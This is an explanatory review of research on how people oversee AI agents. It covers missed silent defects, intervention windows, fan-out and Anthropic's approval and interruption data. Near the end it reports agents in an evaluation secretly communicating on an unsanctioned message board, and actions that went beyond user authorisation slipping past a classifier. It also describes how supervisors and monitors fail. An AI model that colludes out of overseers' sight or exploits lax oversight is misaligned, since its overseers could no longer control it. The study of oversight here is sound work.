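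When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that divided attention caused the problem, rather than monitoring itself. The result doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because malfunctions came more than once a minute and the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. "Complacency" may also be a slightly unfair word for the problem, because the experimenters had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they had also warned them that the automated monitoring was not completely reliable.

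Operators of AI agents often divide their attention in the same way, since much of an agent's appeal is that its user can do something else while it works. Experience may not protect them from complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

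### Code that looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether supervisors notice a coding agent's errors. In the study, 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the other two the code failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

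The study separates three things that people might mean by oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were, based on their ratings of their own thoroughness and confidence.
- Behavioural oversight is what they did to check the work, such as reading the code, running their own tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the seeded defect.

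Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed it. In a scheduling task, the code merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 fixed it.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of success. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. The high ratings are partly due to the study design, because participants moved on only once they were satisfied, but developers also accept an agent's work at that point in practice.

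Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, so most of the 43 failures did not come from a lack of activity.

| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
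| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

The 39% slightly understates how often participants noticed defects, because it excludes the four in the last row. Counting those, participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%. People in the largest group would have looked diligent in a log of their actions. One of them could have run the billing example many times without learning anything, whereas one test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero.

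Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. Among people who fixed only one of the two defects, most felt they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on successful tasks (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time presumably went on the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

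More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified the visible failures but give no detection rate for them. A high rate would show little anyway, because participants couldn't hand in code that failed the checks. Overall, seeing a visible failure didn't make people more careful afterwards. They fixed 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% after. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this difference suggestive.

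After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions", and if others had too, they may only have become more willing to call code defective. The study doesn't report false alarms on the correct code, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. But there is some sign of real improvement. When their checks exposed a defect, participants recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

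### A better display of the agent's work

If people run the wrong checks, a better display might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

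In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three experimental summaries. They caught nine of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart would encourage that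 mistake, since a sensible plan can contain a badly executed step.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages the paper reports.

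| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error also felt more confident. One possible reason is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent classified as met, even when the classification was wrong.

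These samples are too small to settle much. With the correction for small counts, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2, but two judgements account for the whole increase. Catching 13 of 24 errors is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72% if every judgement is independent, and the range is probably wider here because each person made several. A study would need roughly 140 wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

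Small studies can still show that a problem exists and suggest why. Participants in the third study knew that their job was to judge whether each answer was right. They had the agent's full record and could search the web, but they still accepted 22 of the 48 wrong answers. Unless these employees were very unusual, this is evidence that other users miss errors too.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

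*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested supervision when the threat comes from the web page. Dark patterns are deceptive designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. The tasks included 16 kinds of dark pattern, and the researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about.

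The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its detailed results show that people avoided the manipulation more often in only ten. In four others, everybody avoided it in both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse with supervision. Some gains were large. Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, and of trick questions from 45% to 82%. Avoidance of unnecessary registration fell from 40% to 25%, but with 22 people split evenly between the two conditions, a difference that size amounts to one or two participants.

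Supervisors often avoided dark patterns without recognising them. They stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. In signal detection terms, at least part of the benefit of supervision may come from a lower threshold for stopping the agent rather than greater sensitivity to manipulation. The study included no websites without dark patterns, so it could not measure how often supervisors stopped the agent needlessly. Some of the success was also due to the agent, because Operator could avoid some dark patterns without help.

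The benefit came with drawbacks. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. They focused on whatever the agent had selected, and one said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control when the agent chose between reasonable options without asking.

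Participants supervised by watching recordings of an agent, which they could pause or skip to show disagreement. With a live agent, they would have had to wait and might have looked away, so the study may overstate how closely people watch in practice.

### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

The missed errors described so far happened within a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the long run, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People need to know a task to catch an agent's mistakes, and they keep that knowledge by doing the task, which the agent now does for them. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company treats tired users' approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

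Others think that people don't need to follow every step as long as they can intervene when it matters, and that watching less is a sensible use of time. Supporters of this view can point to usage records in which experienced users interrupt agents more often than newcomers do. If experience only made people passive, we would expect them to interrupt less.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and some steps of their argument have stronger evidence than others. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some direct support for the link between skill and detection, since better programmers fixed more silent defects. For the claim that skills fade, Mitchell and colleagues rely on Bainbridge's account of process operators and a range of studies of AI use, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. This evidence is far from measuring whether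 someone has become worse at catching an agent's errors.

The evidence against skill loss is also thin. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control after ten minutes of automation, but ten minutes is too short to show what happens over months. In *Looks Fine to Me*, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing defects than less frequent users. This is slight evidence against skill loss, but the frequent users may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

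Distinguishing lapses of attention from loss of skill would help, because they have different remedies. A break or a change of task may restore a tired supervisor's attention but won't restore forgotten knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures for both, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

They also answer the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They say better displays are necessary, but people rarely study every detail, and an explanation can itself increase misplaced trust. Microsoft's third study is consistent with this but too small to establish it.

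Even if people keep their skills, being able to intervene isn't enough, because they also need to know when to do it. A failed check can alert them, and so can an agent that stops to ask. But in all 43 failures with silent defects, the participant had the code open and could edit it, and in most cases didn't know there was a reason to. Relying on people to intervene when needed therefore works much better where failures are visible, and Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" applies to agents too.

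Researchers could test whether supervisors lose skill by giving the same operators planted errors at the start of a job and again months later, with one group regularly doing the work unaided. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in everyday work as well, so that a missed one can prompt a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

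Bainbridge argues that artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the machine. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. An employer who plants errors should therefore plant few and also count false alarms on the agent's untouched work. If supervisors catch more planted errors but also raise more false alarms, they may only have become more suspicious.

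## Whether there is time to intervene and a way to undo

A supervisor who finds 90% of an agent's faults may still prevent little harm if they find most of them after the damage is done. Researchers therefore need to record when a supervisor notices a fault, as well as whether they notice it.

### Four parts of a response

An intervention succeeds only if four things fit inside the intervention window, between the first sign of trouble and the moment when the harm becomes permanent:

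1. Noticing, which lasts from the first visible sign until the operator suspects a problem.
2. Understanding, which lasts until the operator has decided what to do.
3. Acting, which means finding the right control and using it.
4. The agent's own stopping time, which lasts until its last action ends.

Stopping time is easy to overlook because it begins after the operator has already given the command to stop. In Joshi's trials, a 30-second command ran to the end after the operator pressed Ctrl+C, so stopping could have taken almost 30 seconds.

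An experimenter can time an operator's response by planting a fault at a known moment in a copy of a real environment. The log records when the operator used a control and when the agent's last action ended. The operator's first check or question marks only roughly where noticing ended and understanding began. To measure the window for intervening, the experimenter can let a second copy of the agent continue without intervention and record when it does something irreversible. Some faults have no window, because the harmful command is also the first sign of trouble.

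Suppose the operator has 30 seconds to intervene. They are watching the agent in nine runs out of ten and reading something else in the tenth.

| | Watching | Reading something else |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 s | 90 s |
| Understanding | 8 s | 12 s |
| Acting | 3 s | 3 s |
| Agent's stopping time | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 20 s | 110 s |

The average response takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 110 = 29 seconds, which is within the 30-second window, but one response in ten comes 80 seconds too late. An operator who always took 29 seconds would have the same average and never be late. Faster buttons wouldn't bring the first operator's late responses inside the window, but an alert that cut the 90-second delay to five seconds would.

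Windows also vary in length. If half of them last 10 seconds and half last 60, the average window is 35 seconds, which is still longer than the average response. But the operator is in time only when they are watching and the window lasts 60 seconds. If watching and window length are unrelated, that happens in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of runs.

The most useful figure is the share of runs in which the operator finishes responding before the window for intervening closes. It also includes runs in which the operator never notices anything. Those runs have no response time, so an average response time has to leave them out, which makes the operator look faster than they are.

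### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, is a clear case of an override that did not give operators effective control. Boeing had added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a small adjustable wing on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and activated when that sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

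Pilots had two ways to override MCAS. They could use switches on the control wheel to run the stabiliser's electric motor and stop or reverse the movement, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high. They could also disconnect the motor with a separate pair of cutout switches, but then they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. On the first, a Lion Air crew countered several MCAS movements, realised that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. According to ThePrint, they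 had taken three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and halt MCAS.

A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day, October 29, 2018, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with the electric switches, but their last few corrections were only partial. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

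KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, found that the crew were "running out of time to find a solution". Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training. False airspeed and altitude warnings hid the real problem, and the stall warning, which shakes the control column, may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel moving. The pilots responded to the growing force on the column rather than to the trim movement causing it. That force eventually exceeded 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

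On these flights, the time the crew had to intervene depended on how fully they corrected each movement of the stabiliser. A full correction put it back roughly where it had been, which gave them more time to work out the cause. Once their corrections became smaller than the movements they were correcting, they began to run out of time.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, knew about the instructions Boeing had issued after the first 737 MAX crash, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. A timeline from BEA, the French investigator, puts the second automatic stabiliser movement at 05:40:22. The pilots cut out the stabiliser's motor at 05:40:37, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. When MCAS issued another command six seconds later,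 the override kept the stabiliser from moving.

But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had disconnected the motor that could have corrected this. Both pilots tried to correct the trim with the hand wheel but couldn't. More than two minutes later, the flight recorder logged two brief electric nose-up movements, so somebody had probably reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds afterwards, and all 157 people on board died.

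Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. In comments on the Ethiopian draft report, described by AIN (2022), the US board argued that if the crew had used electric trim as expected, the control forces would have stayed manageable, even after the cutout. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of aviation regulators, attributed more of the problem to the procedure. It recommended that the manual stress using electric trim before the cutout switches, because the hand wheel gets harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. Both views imply that the cutout switches gave effective control only to a crew that had already corrected most of the trim error.

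An AI agent's stop control could have the same weakness. If an operator revokes an agent's credentials halfway through moving a database, the agent can do no more damage, but it can't finish or reverse the move either.

### The assumed pilot response

Boeing's safety assessment relied on an assumption about how fast pilots would respond. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed one second to recognise a failure and three to react. According to the regulators' panel, quoted in Bellamy (2019), the reasoning was that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move only slightly more than one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If nobody intervened, a single activation could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The panel found no studies that supported the assumed times.

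Of the three crews, one took more than three minutes to halt MCAS, one never worked out the cause, and one used the cutout quickly but while the aircraft was still out of trim. A single assumed response time could not represent such different responses.

The NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested its assumption. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have and timed pilots' responses. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so those pilots had no shaking column and no false airspeed or altitude warnings. The real crews had to recognise the stabiliser's movement amid all of these. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses, and recommended that safety assessments take all of them into account.

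Evaluators could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. If one agent does one obviously wrong thing while the operator has nothing else to do, the test measures a best-case response time.

Boeing changed the software so that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, only once for each erroneous reading, and never with more force than a pilot could overcome with the control column. These changes prevent the fault or give pilots more time to intervene, without requiring them to react faster.

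Giving operators more information can help too, but it takes time to absorb. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once while automation took over some of the work. Displays that explained the automation's state and the reasons for its actions increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. The aviators kept track of the situation much better when they chose to hand over a task than when the system forced the change. The study did not time emergency responses, but its results suggest that an operator who receives control unexpectedly will need longer to understand the situation.

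### How reversibility changes the window

If an operator can undo an action, there is still time to intervene after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database at noon. Without backups, the operator can only intervene before the command runs. If the company backs up the database every midnight and keeps each backup for a week, the operator has up to a week to notice the deletion and restore everything except that morning's records. An operator may therefore have seconds to prevent part of the harm from an action and days to reverse the rest.

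A backup gives operators more time to intervene only if it is intact and somebody can restore it. In one of the bug reports that Yan collected, a corrupted file had reached the backups before anyone noticed. Other actions are reversible only in a technical sense. An operator can delete a message from a public channel, but people who have read it will still know what it said.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair harm they have caused. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop, each of which starts after an agent has caused harm. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To recover well, the agent must delete the message, check who still has access to the file, post it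 in the right channel and tell the people affected. Agents have either 15 or 50 steps per task.

The researchers first collected 1,130 judgements from people comparing written recovery plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones that also dealt with the long term. But when two people rated the same plans, they often disagreed. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

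Li and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and with two methods of choosing among ten draft plans. In the first, GPT-4.1 chose a plan using a list of qualities that people had said they valued. In the second, a small model trained on the 1,130 judgements chose the plan. Human judges compared the resulting recoveries in pairs. From their choices, the researchers estimated that people would prefer the first method to Claude alone 61% of the time and the second 67%. The advantage was clearest when agents had only 15 steps.

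These results show that choosing among plans improves recovery, but they don't measure how much of the harm the agents undid, since a judge can prefer one repair to another when both are poor. The agent also starts the benchmark knowing that harm has occurred, whereas an operator has to discover it first, and that delay can make recovery impossible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery depends on reliable detection and that some harm is permanent.

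A test of operators could cover the missing steps by letting an agent make a harmful but repairable change, leaving the operator to discover it, and recording how long the repair takes and what damage remains. The operator should be allowed to use the agent for the repair, since many would in practice, but any new damage the agent causes would count against the result.

### Irreversibility budgets

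Approving each step separately can fail when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a company has three copies of its customer records, and an agent is freeing up storage. Deleting the first copy is harmless because two remain, and deleting the second can still be undone from the last copy. The third deletion uses the same command and permission, but it destroys the records. An operator who had approved the first two deletions would have little reason to look harder at the third.

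Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget to deal with this. Each tool call *a* gets a score ι(*a*) from 0, for fully reversible, to 1. The agent's running total after *t* calls is

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total score of the agent's actions reaches a budget set by the person in command, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. For example, if sending an email scores 0.1 and the budget is 2, the agent pauses after 20 emails. It must also show its planned calls in advance, with their expected effect on the budget.

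A group of agents can also share a budget for irreversible change. In Sahoo's invented drone mission, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group budget stops the drones from causing a lot of irreversible change together while each stays within its own budget.

The framework is an untested proposal that Sahoo illustrates with a scenario, and simply adding up the scores has problems. With a budget of 5, a drone could take five completely irreversible actions before the running total made it pause. A separate limit on single actions would prevent that. Fixed scores also understate the danger in the storage example. If every deletion scores 0.1, destroying the last copy of the records brings the total to only 0.3. The score for a deletion would have to depend on how many copies are left, so the software would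 need information about the other copies.

At the other extreme, a long run of nearly harmless actions can exhaust the budget and interrupt the operator needlessly. How often this happens would depend on how common irreversible actions are in ordinary use, which usage records can help show. Even with these faults, a running total gives the operator a reason to stop and look at the run as a whole, which separate approvals don't.

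### How many agents one person can supervise

The time an operator needs for one agent also limits how many they can supervise. Research on robots provides a simple way to estimate the number. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time (NT) as how long a robot can be ignored, on average, before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs, on average, to bring it back to its best. The number of robots that one person can manage, called the fan-out, is then at most

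fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6, because the operator can attend to five other agents while the first works alone.

If the agents differ, each must be able to work alone for as long as the operator spends on all the others. If an agent that can work alone for only three minutes replaces one of the six, the operator can no longer keep up, because the other five need ten minutes of attention in total.

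Six is also an optimistic limit for identical agents, since it keeps the operator busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, staying below 70% would allow at most four agents.

The two times in the formula are hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. The estimates were consistently too high. In practice, people redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead, and gave them shorter goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. For the same reason, an operator may not leave an AI agent alone for an hour even if a benchmark shows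 that it can work alone for that long.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

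fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example waits three minutes before the operator attends to it, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3 (10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3).

To measure waiting, researchers had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. The participants had to replan missions when targets or threats changed.

| What the drone was waiting for | Mean | Standard deviation |
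|---|---|---|
| The operator to solve its problem (part of IT) | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| The operator to realise that it needed attention | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Failing to notice a problem took up far more time than solving it or queuing. The spread was nearly as large as the average, so some delays were much longer than the average suggests. Including the waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. In the example of six agents, a 36% reduction would leave about four and a 67% reduction about two.

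The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A veto period guarantees a minimum time to intervene, but the operator still has to be watching. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. In the harder sessions, its users focused on improving the schedule and lost track of drones that needed help immediately.

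Only three people used each version, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The researchers also counted an operator as unaware whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, which would include someone sitting still and thinking. The simulation ran several times faster than real missions, so its times in seconds don't apply to other work. The finding most likely to apply to AI agents is that operators can lose more time by not noticing problems than by fixing them.

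Fan-out has a more basic limitation as a measure of control, because neglect time measures how long an agent performs well without attention, not how quickly it can do harm. An agent might do useful work for an hour without help and still be able to delete a shared branch within seconds. An operator who visits six agents in turn, for two minutes each, leaves every agent alone for ten minutes at a time. That schedule can't protect against an error that must be caught within 30 seconds unless an alert calls the operator back. For actions like that, the number of agents one person can safely supervise depends more on alerts, permissions and backups than on the person's speed.

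### When agents affect one another

The fan-out formula assumes the agents are independent. Crandall and colleagues take this to mean that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. AI agents working on the same project often meet neither condition. If one agent changes a shared file incorrectly, several others may build on the mistake, and each will then need the operator's attention. Correcting the first agent is not enough, because the operator also has to find out which others used the file.

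Agents may also be less isolated from each other than their operators believe. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model or read the same faulty document. If all six agents in the example need help at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes. Testing an operator with one fault at a time would not measure this delay, so some trials should plant the same fault in several agents at once.

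## What approval and interruption records show

Planting faults and timing responses requires an experiment, usually with a few dozen people. A company that runs an agent has records from far more users, because its software can log every approval, refusal and interruption. The logs also show how long the agent works before stopping and how often it stops to ask a question. They usually don't show whether the operator was right to approve or interrupt.

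### Anthropic's usage figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and from agents its customers build, where it can see only individual tool calls. It sampled 998,481 of those calls.

Newer Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed.

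That may be true of many users, but the figures have other possible explanations. Someone who approves every action can object by refusing at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, interrupting is the main way to object during a run. Anthropic acknowledges this difference. The higher interruption rate could therefore reflect the same objections made through a different control.

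Longer turns also give users more actions to object to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. A user who objects to one action in 200 would interrupt about 2.5% of five-action turns and 6% of 12-action turns, even if they watched both equally closely.

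The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The February comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Turn length is the time the agent worked before stopping. The user may have watched all of it, so it doesn't measure how long the agent was unsupervised.

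Claude sorted the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped itself | Why users interrupted it |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches (35%) | To supply missing context or corrections (32%) |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | It was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
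| To ask for missing credentials or access (12%) | They wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) |
| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

Only about a third of interruptions were clearly attempts to correct the agent, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many errors people noticed.

Among tool calls made by customers' agents, Claude classified 87% as involving a person on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when none was involved. The figures may also miss reviews that customers do later in systems Anthropic can't see.

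Claude also classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, so requiring it to pause before each one might be tolerable. But Claude classified each action separately, so in the earlier example of an agent deleting three copies of a company's records, the last deletion could look as harmless as the first. Also, nearly half the sample was software work, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

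Anthropic sells the product it is studying, and privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying sessions. Outsiders can't check the logs either.

### Objections after the agent has finished

Outsiders can check the data in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collects almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let the agent finish and then sent a correction, a rejection or a failure report. Interruptions therefore made up about one in 11 of their objections. Objecting afterwards is often good enough for code, which the agent can rewrite, but it is too late once the agent has sent an email.

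Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked less often than users interrupted, in only about 3% of turns. The studies may define a question differently, and programmers who publish their logs may not be typical. A count of questions also wouldn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

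### What a 93% approval rate can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic thinks such high rates are a sign that many users approve out of habit.

An approval rate alone can't show whether a supervisor distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two supervisors receive the same 1,000 requests, 70 of which are harmful, and each approves 93%. One refuses 70 at random, and the other refuses the 70 harmful ones.

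| | Refuses at random | Refuses the harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful requests refused | About 5 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Ordinary requests refused | About 65 of 930 | 0 of 930 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | About 65 | 0 |

In general,

approval rate = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, H is the share of harmful requests the supervisor refuses and F is the share of ordinary requests they refuse. The log gives the approval rate but none of the three quantities on the right. If only one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 99%, so a very high rate can also be a sign of good judgement and a good agent.

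The rate also covers only the prompts that still appear. By August, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

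A test with planted commands provides much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, although they knew someone was evaluating them.

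Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as real users do, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8. That is better than guessing, but far below supervisor A's 2.12 in the earlier seeded-fault example.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fading attention, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains users' high approval rates the same way. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

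Even when people think carefully before agreeing with an agent, their judgement may not be independent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an agent on decisions that had two defensible answers. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured. They chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments. Neither answer was wrong, so the analysts missed no errors, but in a log of their decisions, the agent's influence would have looked like simple agreement.

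### The classifier offered in place of the approver

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees.

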